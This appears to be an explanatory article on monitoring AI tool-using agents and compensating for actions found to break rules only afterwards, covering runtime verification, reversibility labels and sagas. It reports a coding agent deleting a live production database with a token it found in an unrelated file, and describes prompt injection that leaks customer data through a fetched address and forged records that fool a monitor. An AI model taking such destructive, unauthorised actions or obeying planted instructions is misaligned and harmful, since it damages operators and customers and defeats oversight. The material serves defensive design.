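# Compensating actions when a violation is detected after an agent has acted

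## Why a violation may be certain only after the agent has acted

A compensating action makes up for an earlier action that has taken effect, as a refund makes up for a wrongful charge. People who deploy AI agents need such actions because the software that checks an agent against rules often cannot confirm a violation until the agent has moved the money or sent the email. Sometimes the software is slow, but quite often no program could have confirmed the violation sooner, because the facts that settle the matter did not yet exist.

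### Agents, traces and monitors

An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. In each step, as *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes it, the model writes out some reasoning and proposes a call, naming a tool and its arguments. The environment executes the call and returns a result, which is added to the text the model reads before its next step. Some calls only fetch information, while others have side effects, which are changes to something outside the agent, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting a file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists a misconfigured deployment and an unauthorized financial transaction among the irreversible effects an agent's plan can have.

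The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results, and it may still be growing. A monitor is a program that checks the trace against a rule and gives a verdict. Most of the theory below comes from runtime verification, the field that studies monitors, which is older than language-model agents. A monitor has only the trace to go on. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that if the model writes that a supervisor has approved a payment, that sentence is not evidence of an approval. The monitor needs a record from the system that holds the approvals.

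As a running example, suppose a shop's support agent handles a complaint about order 17 by refunding the customer $240 at 10:00. It writes the refund into the ledger at 10:01, emails the customer at 10:02 and closes the ticket at 10:05. The shop has two rules. Rule A requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $200, recorded within 60 minutes of the refund. Rule B forbids a second refund on the same order.

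Whether a verdict can prevent a call's effect depends on where the monitor is placed. In some set-ups, the software holds a proposed call while the monitor checks it and releases it only if the verdict permits. In others, the monitor only receives a report that the call took place. Ferrando notes that a verdict that arrives after the call has gone out can support a later reaction but cannot prevent that call's effect. So if the refund at 10:00 breaks a rule, the key question is whether anything available at 10:00 could have established the violation.

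### Provisional and final verdicts

The standard account of when a verdict is certain is that of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. It builds on linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The logic applies to whole executions, which it idealises as endless, whereas a working monitor only ever has the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore give a rule three possible values on an unfinished trace. Write u for the trace so far, φ for the rule and σ for any endless continuation. The verdict on u is then

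- satisfied, if uσ obeys φ for every σ;
- violated, if uσ breaks φ for every σ;
- inconclusive, if some continuations obey φ and others break it.

One of their examples is the rule that no thread may start before the program has finished its initialisation. The rule is permanently broken if a thread starts too early, and permanently met if initialisation finishes with no thread started. Until one of these happens, the verdict is "inconclusive".

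A verdict of satisfied or violated under this definition is final because it holds for every possible continuation of the trace. Any other verdict is provisional. The monitors that Bauer and colleagues construct report a final verdict on the shortest trace that determines it. If such a monitor is still inconclusive, a better algorithm would also be inconclusive on the same trace.

"Inconclusive" covers situations that look quite different to a shop manager. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), who work on business processes, use a finer scale in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. A rule is temporarily violated when the trace so far breaks it but some continuation would satisfy it, and permanently violated when no continuation would. Satisfaction can likewise be temporary or permanent. A screen that shows rule A as "violated" at 10:00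 is accurate in the temporary sense, but it is a poor reason to reverse the refund, because the supervisor may approve it at 10:30.

Rule A covers every refund the agent will ever make, so no finite trace can conclusively satisfy it, because the next refund might violate it. For a single refund, though, a monitor can determine conclusively whether the rule was satisfied or violated. From here on, the verdict on rule A means the verdict for order 17.

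### A rule that has to wait

Rule A requires that whenever a refund above $200 on order x occurs, an approval for x occurs within 60 minutes. Plain temporal logic expresses order but not duration, so the deadline requires a timed version of the logic. Bauer and colleagues extend the same three verdicts to that version. Suppose no supervisor ever responds.

| Time | Event | Verdict on rule A for order 17 |
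|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent refunds $240 | Inconclusive; temporarily violated |
| 10:01 | Agent writes the ledger | Inconclusive; temporarily violated |
| 10:02 | Agent emails the customer | Inconclusive; temporarily violated |
| 10:05 | Agent closes the ticket | Inconclusive; temporarily violated |
| Just after 11:00 | None | Violated, and final |

If a supervisor had recorded an approval at 10:40, the verdict would have changed to satisfied then, and that verdict too would have been final. At 10:00 both outcomes are still possible, and the trace up to then is the same in both.

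Checking every call before it runs does not help here. Elkoussy and Perez's online gate appends the proposed call to the trace and blocks it only if an enforceable rule is then definitively violated. Rule A is not definitively violated at 10:00, so such a gate would correctly release the refund. The violation becomes certain an hour later, after the agent has also changed the ledger, told the customer and closed the ticket.

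The violation is uncertain at first because it depends on the claim that no approval exists. Later records can't change the fact that the agent refunded $240, but an approval that is missing at 10:00 may exist by 10:40. Rules that depend on something being absent are common in offices (the customer has not objected, nobody else has claimed the credit), and applying them means treating an empty search result as a fact. The absence becomes final at the 11:00 deadline, because any approval created after that is too late to count.

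Even then, the monitor has to detect that 11:00 has passed. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which either a fault produces an event before time 1, or no fault occurs and the first event comes after time 100. A monitor that changes state only when it reads an event cannot conclude at time 1 that no fault has occurred, because it has no event to read. Bollig's remedy is a timeout or another mechanism that reacts to the passage of time. Rule A needs one too, because the next entry in the trace after 10:05 might be tomorrow's first ticket. Without a timer, the monitor would then not issue the 11:00 verdict until tomorrow morning.

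The shop could remove this delay by requiring an approval to be recorded before any refund above $200. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses backward-looking rules of this kind, such as one that requires an earlier approval for a destructive action. These rules depend only on what happened before the agent proposes the call, so a monitor with complete records can decide immediately. However, the customer has to wait for a supervisor, which is presumably why the shop allowed an hour's grace.

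### A rule with no deadline

Without the 60-minute limit, the rule would say only that a supervisor must eventually approve every refund above $200, and a monitor could never reach a verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves this for the general pattern, in which every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. Any finite trace can continue with requests forever and no acknowledgement, which violates the rule, or with acknowledgements forever, which satisfies it, so no finite trace settles the verdict. The Isabelle/HOL proof assistant has checked the paper's proofs.

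The position is slightly better for the single refund on order 17, because the supervisor's approval would permanently satisfy the undated rule. But waiting would never make a violation certain, since the supervisor could always approve the refund later.

Rules like this are not rare. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 temporal-logic formulas from a public collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors had only one state, which always outputs "inconclusive". They also describe rules for which a verdict is possible at the start of a run but becomes impossible partway through, and they call a trace that has reached this point "ugly". It helps an operator to know in advance whether a rule is still undecided or can never be decided, because the two cases call for different plans.

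The impossibility argument depends on traces that may go on forever, but business processes end. De Giacomo and colleagues use a logic for finite traces, in which a complete trace either contains the required event or does not, so a rule that the event must eventually occur can be decided at the last step. Elkoussy and Perez do something similar with agents. Their gate skips rules of this kind, which they evaluate once execution has ended, when the run's effects are all in place.

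The result also depends on who decides that the run is over. The agent stops at 10:05. If the shop closed the trace then, an undated approval rule and rule A would both be reported as violated, even though rule A's deadline was still 55 minutes away. Supervisors give the approvals, and they keep working after the agent closes a ticket. The trace therefore has to include their records and stay open until no approval can still arrive in time. That means 11:00 for rule A, but for the undated rule the shop has to choose a date, perhaps the monthly closing of the books.

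### A monitor that lags behind the agent

Rule B also has no deadline, but a violation of it is final immediately. Suppose another clerk had refunded order 17 earlier that morning. The agent's refund at 10:00 is then the second, and no later event can change that. If the monitor reports the violation only at 10:10 because it reads the payment log in ten-minute batches, the monitor causes the entire delay.

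Detection lag is the time between the act that breaks a rule and the monitor's final verdict of violation. The first part comes from the rule and lasts until the trace contains enough to establish the violation. The second comes from the monitor and lasts until it reports the violation. For rule A with an instant monitor, these are 60 minutes and zero. For rule B with ten-minute batches, they are zero and up to ten minutes. Faster software can remove only the part that comes from the monitor.

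Operators accept monitor lag because holding every call for a check slows the agent down. In Ferrando's architecture, each monitor is configured to run either synchronously, with the call on hold, or asynchronously, alongside the agent. An asynchronous or late result cannot change a decision that the system has already finalised.

How much harm a small monitoring lag allows depends on how early the warning signs appear. Kekatos and colleagues replayed stored runs of 1,931 successful attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. At least one of their rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the warning came early, the median lead was one tool call. In STAC, a collection of attack chains built from individually harmless steps, 61.5% of the chains triggered a rule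 only at the last step. A monitor running one call behind the agent would have reported all of these last-step cases after the harm. These figures come from replaying old traces without a live agent, so they don't measure how an agent would have behaved after a gate stopped it.

Removing the lag for rule B takes more than a quick lookup. Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every completed effect within a safety rule under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, so that each check runs against the actual list of completed effects. A mandatory check must reject every call that would break the rule, and a rejection or failed check must block the call. The second condition is easy to overlook. Without it, two agents can look up order 17 at the same moment, both find no earlier refund, and both pay, even though each lookup was correct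 when it ran. Designers must either make the check and the release one indivisible step or argue separately that the overlap is harmless.

Ferrando also separates attempts from completed effects. If the gate blocks a second refund, the customer has received only one, and rule B has not been violated. A monitor that counted attempts would still record a permanent violation, and under a policy of blocking on any violation, it would then reject legitimate refunds too. Compensation depends on this distinction because a blocked attempt has no effects to compensate for.

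### Evidence that arrives late or never

The verdict on rule A just after 11:00 is final only if the trace is complete up to 11:00. Suppose a supervisor recorded an approval at 10:50 in a separate system, and the record reached the monitor at 11:20. The shop complied with the rule, but the monitor wrongly reported a violation, and any compensation that followed would have taken money back from a customer who was entitled to it. Ferrando's model orders events by delivery rather than by timestamp and does not address clock synchronisation, so a monitor for rule A has to use the time written on the approval rather than the order in which it arrived. The monitor also has to wait for late records. If the approval system sends its records every 15 minutes, the earliest safe time for a final verdict is 11:15.

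Evidence of a violation may arrive arbitrarily late or never. Bollig gives an example in which every fault eventually produces a visible sign, but there is no limit on the delay, so a clean record up to any given date does not rule out a fault. In another of his examples, the faulty and faultless runs produce identical observations, so an observer can wait forever without learning which one occurred. The double refund could be either kind of case. If the earlier refund shows up only when the customer mentions it, the shop will find out at some unknown date or not at all.

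A record can also arrive on time but contain too little information. According to Ferrando, no monitor can be exact if two traces look the same to it but only one satisfies the rule. For example, if an approval has no order number, the monitor can't tell whether it was meant for order 17 or order 18.

Existing records of agent behaviour rarely show whether or when an action was approved. Kekatos and colleagues searched three collections for explicit approvals and found them in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 records from R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. All three collections give the order of the calls but no real timestamps, so rule A could not be evaluated on them, because an approval after 40 minutes looks the same as one after four hours. To show that the difference matters, Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own timed logs.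 In these logs, under a 24-hour limit, the same data export is allowed 12 hours after the user's consent but counts as a violation after 48.

Treating missing approvals as refusals can cause rules to flag harmless runs. The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so a rule that "risky actions need approval" becomes "no risky actions". The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested fired on 29.3% of harmless runs and 70.1% of successful attacks. Better logging would not supply the missing approvals, because each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, and the user has no later turn in which to approve an action.

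These test collections were built to measure whether attacks succeed, and an organization that designs its own logs can do much better. The same researchers found this to be true of τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 trajectories.

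Finally, a record may be false. One of the rules that Kekatos and colleagues tried flags transfers to any payee who does not appear in earlier account data. Planting a single line formatted like a directory entry removed the flag from 94% of 403 flagged banking runs. When the rule accepted payees only from the results of lookups that the agent itself had issued, that figure fell to zero for the attacks they tested. The monitor treats a verdict based on a forged approval as final, and only an investigation outside the trace is likely to reopen it.

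### Possible responses

If the verdict comes after an action has taken effect, the shop can run compensating actions or restore stored data to an earlier version (rollback). While the verdict is pending, the shop can hide the action's effects until they are released (staging), let the action proceed by default (fail-open), block it by default (fail-closed), or hand the decision to a human reviewer (escalation).

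## Which effects of an agent's actions can be undone

Suppose the monitor reports just after 11:00 that the refund on order 17 broke rule A. How much of the agent's work the shop can then correct depends on whether a later action can reverse each effect and whether the shop could have delayed that effect before it left the shop.

### Sorting effects by two questions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether they can be undone. An action a is reversible if another action a⁻¹ can restore the world to its state before a (exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id). It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost would be prohibitive. These definitions concern the outside world. If an agent refunds a customer $240, deleting the refund from the text the model reads doesn't recover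 the money.

Delay matters most for effects that no later action can repair. Nobody can make a customer unread an email, but the shop can hold the email for an hour. Taken together, the two questions give four classes:

- reversible, if a later action restores the earlier state exactly;
- compensable, if a later action makes up for the effect but leaves residue;
- delayable, if no later action makes up for the effect but the shop can hold it back;
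- irreversible, if no later action makes up for the effect and holding it back would defeat its purpose.

An offer in a negotiation is irreversible in this sense. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that an agent can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without sending it.

| Action | Can a later action reverse it? | Can the shop delay it? | Class |
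|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $240 | Partly, by charging the customer again | Yes | Compensable |
| Write the ledger | Yes, by restoring the old entry | Yes | Reversible |
| Email the customer | No | Yes, until it is sent | Delayable, then irreversible |
| Close the ticket | Yes, by reopening it | Yes | Reversible |

The two entries marked "reversible" are reversible only under certain conditions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever wants to restore it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Many accounting systems allow only additions. In those systems, the shop would have to post a correcting entry and leave the wrong one visible, so the ledger entry would be compensable. Closing the ticket may also send the customer an automatic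 survey, which reopening the ticket does not recall.

Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish effects that are hard to recover, meaning that recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The distinction is useful because an operator may have a good chance of recovering the data but be unable to do it alone.

### When an undo stops working

An undo that works at 10:01 may no longer work at 11:00, most simply because it has a time limit. An undo window protects against a late verdict only if it is longer than the detection lag. For example, an email program that lets the sender cancel a message for 30 seconds doesn't help with rule A, which has a 60-minute deadline.

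Sometimes an agent can no longer roll back an action by the time it reads the result of its call. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that writes to SQLite, a small database program. Each update was already permanent when the tool returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. They could still restore the old value if they had saved it beforehand and nobody had changed the same row since.

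An effect is also harder to undo once other people have built on it. In another of their tests, an agent edited a text file and a second writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased the second writer's work every time. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both writers had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged.

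An undo command can remove the wrong change. In Git, a version-control system, a contributor saved a new version on top of the agent's. The command for dropping the latest version then removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's in place. A test of an undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives. A test that only compares the result with the starting state would pass an undo that also erased later work.

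Reactions by outsiders are even harder to undo, because the agent's operator may not know about them. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. The withdrawal succeeds, but it does not undo what the supplier did in the meantime. They call this phantom compensation. Similarly, the customer on order 17 might read the email at 10:03 and order a replacement from another shop, and charging the $240 back would not cancel the replacement order.

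### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry) showed how difficult it can be to judge what is recoverable soon after the damage. PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential mismatch while working in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, which hosted the data. The request deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

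Crane believed the volume's backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest usable backup was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything else. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Drivers were arriving to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Some newer subscribers were missing from the restored database even though the payment company was still billing them.

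The deleted data was recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer was running again with all its data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used, though an off-site one seems likely.

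Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its dashboard 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used the programming interface, where the same deletion ran immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the programming interface and also delays the deletion of backups. This kind of undo is a delay, since the customer cancels a scheduled deletion before it happens.

The deletion was hard for PocketOS to recover from but not irreversible, because the company couldn't reach the surviving copy itself and depended on Railway's engineers. Recovering the data also could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses. PocketOS couldn't safely have restored Friday's database unchanged, because that would have erased any bookings customers had entered over the weekend.

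### Data that leaves through a read-only call

Reading leaves the source unchanged but can still do harm, because the request sends information to whoever answers it. Suppose the shop's agent checks a delivery policy on a courier's web page where an attacker has planted instructions. The agent follows them and fetches a second web address that has the customer's name and order details written into it. Although the tool only retrieves a page, the attacker's server receives the details as part of the address.

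Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, counts such a transmission as an effect even if the tool is nominally read-only. No later action by the shop can reverse it. Restoring all of the shop's own records would not change what the attacker knows, and the shop has no authority over the attacker's server and cannot check that every copy is gone.

How a read should be classified depends on where the request goes and what the agent has already read. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools (MCP), describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An email search that is safe in one session can therefore start a leak in another.

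Waghmare and Sufi built this idea into a gate. Once the session has read any data, the gate treats every call that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the operator has approved the destination in advance. They replayed stored runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule requiring approval before every write would have applied to that action in 18 of the 29 attacks, while the gate would have required approval in all 29. The 11 extra cases all came from treating web reads as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate needed 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, a replay can't show how often a person would have responded correctly to these requests.

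### How a tool gets its label

Software that decides whether an agent may act alone needs a tool call's reversibility class before the call runs, so someone or something must label the tool beforehand. A developer can write the label, as in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which covers 536 tools on 20 servers and includes rules that can lower the class for particular arguments. A label can also depend on preparation, so an edit to a private file counts as restorable if the operator's software has saved a copy first. If the save fails, the stricter class applies.

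Even careful labellers can disagree. Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the registry's and 67 were stricter. This is weak evidence about accuracy because the reviewer was a coauthor and had AI assistance. The reasons for the differences included whether to assume that an outsider had seen the change and who was responsible for the recovery. A tool's name rarely settles such points. For example, the effect of closing a browser tab can depend on the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, they recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but lost it in Safari.

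An MCP server may also label each tool it offers with four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it deals with outside parties. If the developer leaves the hints blank, the standard's deliberately pessimistic defaults apply, and the client (the program that runs the agent) should assume that the tool makes changes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders. Clients mostly use the hints to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. Under the standard, clients should not trust hints from an untrusted server, which could mark a tool read-only even though it deletes files.

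None of the hints indicates whether an undo exists, what resources it requires or when it expires. Trofimov and Novikov found that none covers compensation or staging either. Systems such as RAC, which compensates for effects, and Atomix, which holds them back, therefore rely on properties that their own developers declare for each tool.

Many developers give no hints. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools on public servers, 26.0% had none, while *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) puts the figure at 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Much of the gap comes from one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools in the census and filled in every field. Without that publisher, the census figure rises to 47.2%. In the full census, only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful label for whether they were destructive, because the label does not apply to tools marked read-only.

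A third way is to let a model infer the class from the tool's description. The AI system that assisted Sufi's review proposed "no effect" for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

### POLAR's reversibility score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, infer the class from an ontology, here a hand-written set of facts about which tools undo which others. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far, then searches the ontology for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. Each step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. With w for the ontology author's confidence in the recorded fact, the score is

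- w, if another tool is an exact inverse;
- w, if an inverse exists under a condition that holds at the moment, and 0 if the condition fails;
- w × (1 − loss), if another tool compensates but something is lost, such as a fee;
- 0, if the action uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system.

A sequence's score is the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. If the shop recorded a new charge as compensation for a refund, with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.15, the refund would score 0.9 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765 and POLAR would block it. POLAR never carries out the undo, so it doesn't test whether the sequence would work.

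Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Six models each attempted 50 tasks three times in every domain, with and without the gate. The table gives the change in mean task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Models that improved | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
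| Airline | 4 of 6 | +0.182 | −0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | +0.029 | −0.242 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | +0.053 | −0.060 |

The gains were largest for the weaker models on airline tasks, while the two strongest models did worse on those tasks with the gate. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because the ontology lists them as having outside effects. Customers are often entitled to these actions, so a low reversibility score is a poor reason to block them.

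The airline gains also probably did not come from the search for an undo. Kang and colleagues ran one of the weaker models with a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline ontology contains none, so this version refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. Blocking almost every change helps a weak agent wherever the right answer is to change nothing, and these results give no evidence that POLAR did more than that. Task reward also does not measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

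### What a wrong label costs

When a label overstates how easily an action can be undone, the agent can act without asking, and the operator counts on an undo that doesn't exist. Waghmare and Sufi translated the MCP hints of 481 tools into their own classes. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the registry required approval. The registry classes ten of these tools as irreversible, but their hints mark them as read-only. The server is unlikely to catch the mistake, since *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about 90% of destructive MCP tools have no server-side confirmation step. POLAR has a similar weakness, because its gate may approve a refund call if the ontology records that a charge compensates for the refund but omits the email that the refund tool also sends.

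Labels that are too pessimistic cause delays and lose legitimate business. The hints would have required approval for 41 tools that the registry lets an agent use freely, and POLAR's refused returns are the same error in a stricter system. Users complain about such errors immediately, whereas an over-optimistic label causes no trouble until someone needs to undo the action. This is a good argument for Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating an unlabelled tool as irreversible.

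Mistakes about compensation are harder to notice. No combination of hints means "compensable", so the hints must make a refund tool look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If the shop treats refunds as fully reversible, it will charge the $240 back and consider the matter closed, even though it has lost the processing fee and the customer has an email that is no longer true. If it treats refunds as irreversible, it may never look for the partial remedy it has.

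People discover that they were wrong about a delay only when they try to cancel an action. For example, a shop that believes its emails wait in a queue for an hour, when the mail tool sends them immediately, will find out when it tries to stop one. The dashboard's 48-hour delay could have given PocketOS the same false confidence, because it did not apply to the route the agent took.

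## How compensating transactions undo finished steps

A shop that uses a charge to make up for a refund still has to decide when to run the charge, in what order to undo the other steps, and what to do if the charge fails. Database researchers worked on these questions in the 1980s, after encountering tasks too long for an ordinary transaction.

### Why an ordinary transaction is not enough

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Until the program commits the transaction, the database can discard it by restoring the old value of every item it changed. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, list the four properties that make transactions work. A transaction is all-or-nothing (atomicity), it moves the data from one correct state to another (consistency), other transactions do not see its intermediate results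 (isolation), and its outcome lasts once it has committed (durability). Durability means that nobody can discard a committed transaction. Gray (1981) compares a committed transaction to a contract, which the parties can adjust only through further, compensating transactions.

If the refund, the ledger, the email and the ticket on order 17 were all entries in one database, the shop could open a transaction at 10:00, leave it open until the approval deadline at 11:00, and then commit or discard it. But databases usually isolate transactions by locking the items they touch, so anyone else who needed those ledger entries would have to wait until 11:00. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) adds that long transactions are more prone to deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other's locks. It cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of the number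 of items a transaction uses, so twice as many items means 16 times as many deadlocks. Using another mechanism instead of locks doesn't remove the delay, because a transaction that needs the same items still can't commit until the long one has.

The shop also doesn't own all the data. Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicFaaS*, point out that a database can restore old values only because it holds everything the transaction touched. The payment company and the customer's mail provider will not let the shop write old values back into their systems.

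### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem's solution was to give up isolation for the task as a whole and keep it for each step. A saga is a long task split into transactions T1, T2, …, Tn that commit separately, and other people's transactions may run in between. The programmer pairs each step Ti with a compensating transaction Ci. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will occur:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
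- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j with 0 ≤ j < n

Here j is the number of steps that had committed when the saga stopped. Either the whole task finishes, or the system compensates every finished step, starting with the latest.

A compensating transaction often must not return the database to its earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of an airline seat reservation. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, transaction T1 adds one, and two other customers then book, bringing the total to 83. T1's compensation, C1, has to subtract one, leaving 82. Resetting the total to 80 would erase the other two customers' bookings.

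For order 17, the saga looks like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation | Order when undoing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Refund $240 | C1: charge $240 | Fourth |
| T2 | Write the ledger | C2: post a correcting entry | Third |
| T3 | Email the customer | C3: email a correction | Second |
| T4 | Close the ticket | C4: reopen the ticket | First |

If T4 fails, the sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. If the shop decides just after 11:00 to undo everything, it is T1, T2, T3, T4, C4, C3, C2, C1.

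The original guarantee does not cover that last sequence, because j must be less than n. Garcia-Molina and Salem designed sagas for tasks that stop partway. In their scheme, a finished saga needs no further action, and its final step may not have a compensation. Likewise, in the usual life cycle that Colombo and Pace describe, the system discards its stored compensations once the whole task has succeeded. A shop that expects late verdicts must therefore also write C4, and either treat the saga as unfinished until 11:00 or keep the compensations after it ends. Some of the formal languages in Colombo and Pace's survey allow the second option.

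The order is reversed because later steps often build on earlier ones. In Colombo and Pace's example, a bookshop reduces its stock count and then packs the books. To cancel, it must unpack the books before restoring the count, since the count would be wrong if the unpacking failed. But reverse order can cause problems. On order 17, C3 tells the customer that the refund has been reversed before C1 has charged the card. If the card is declined, the customer keeps the refund and the correction is untrue. It would be better to send the correction after the charge, or to word it as notice of an upcoming charge. Colombo and Pace found no general preference in the literature among several orderings, including strictly reversed, all in parallel and chosen by the programmer.

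### Going back or going forward

Compensating the finished steps is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system instead completes the saga by running the missing steps. If the shop's server crashes at 10:03, after the email, backward recovery runs C3, C2 and C1, while forward recovery only closes the ticket.

Forward recovery needs a save-point, a stored copy of the program's state from which it can restart. Suppose the only save-point is after T2 and the crash happens during T4. The system discards the unfinished T4, compensates T3 to get back to the save-point, and then runs T3 and T4 again. The customer receives the original email, a correction, and then the original email again. With a save-point before every step, the system would only have to repeat T4.

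A system that takes a save-point before every step and never abandons a saga needs no compensations. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend this approach for tasks whose compensations are hard to write, but it works only if every step eventually succeeds when retried. It suits a bank adding interest to accounts. It does not fix a refund that broke rule A, because completing the remaining steps leaves the unapproved refund in place.

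### Checking the order with algebra

With four steps, a person can check by eye that every compensation is present and in the right place. For larger programs, researchers use a small algebra. Write a° for the compensation of action a. Colombo, Pace and Abela, in *Compensation-Aware Runtime Monitoring*, define the compensation of a sequence as the reversed sequence of compensations, so that

(abc)° = c°b°a°

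They add one simplifying rule, which is that an action followed immediately by its own compensation cancels, as if neither had happened. Now let r, l, m and t stand for the refund, the ledger entry, the message and the closing of the ticket. The full undo reduces from the middle outwards:

r l m t t° m° l° r° → r l m m° l° r° → r l l° r° → r r° → nothing

If the programmer forgot the correcting entry, the same procedure would stop at r l r°, and the stray l would reveal the mistake.

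Requiring an action and its compensation to be adjacent is sometimes too strict. The sequence r l r° l° contains no such adjacent pair, although it may not matter whether the shop charges the card before or after it corrects the ledger. Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (*A trace semantics for long-running transactions*, 2005) therefore let a° cancel an earlier a if a° is independent of everything in between, meaning that swapping their order makes no difference. They prove that if every action has a cancelling compensation, a program built from such pairs either completes or ends up equivalent to having done nothing. For parts that run in parallel, the proof also requires each part's compensations to be independent of the other parts' compensations.

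These results assume perfect compensations, and even a single fee breaks that assumption. Suppose the payment company charges the shop $2 for each card operation. After the refund and the new charge, the customer has the same money as before and the shop has $4 less, but the algebra still reduces r r° to nothing. Colombo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank reverses a cash withdrawal but deducts its charges. They say that perfect inverses are rare and use cancellation only to check that a system triggers the right compensations in the right order. Butler and colleagues also call the abstraction unrealistic, and they advise engineers to ensure that failures with poor compensations are rare.

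One way to keep the algebra is to specify what must be the same afterwards. Colombo and Pace describe work by Caires and colleagues in which a compensation only has to restore a state equivalent to the original under a chosen relation. A refund cancels a charge if the relation compares only the customer's balance, but not if it also includes the shop's cash. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, makes the same point about a reversed bank transfer. The reversal restores the balance but leaves two transfers in the record, so the business has to decide whether that counts as undone.

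### When others have already used the data

The wrong ledger entry is visible for the hour between T2 and C2, and other programs may act on it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) proposed a condition for this case in *A formal approach to recovery by compensating transactions*. A transaction is dependent on T if it reads data that T wrote. According to Colombo and Pace, the condition is that a compensation is sound if the dependent transactions turn out exactly as they would have if T had never run.

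Suppose the ledger keeps a running total of the day's refunds, which stood at $1,000 before the agent added $240. A clerk then refunds another customer $50, bringing the total to $1,290. C2 subtracts $240 and leaves $1,050, the same total as if the agent had done nothing. The compensation is sound for the clerk's transaction because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order.

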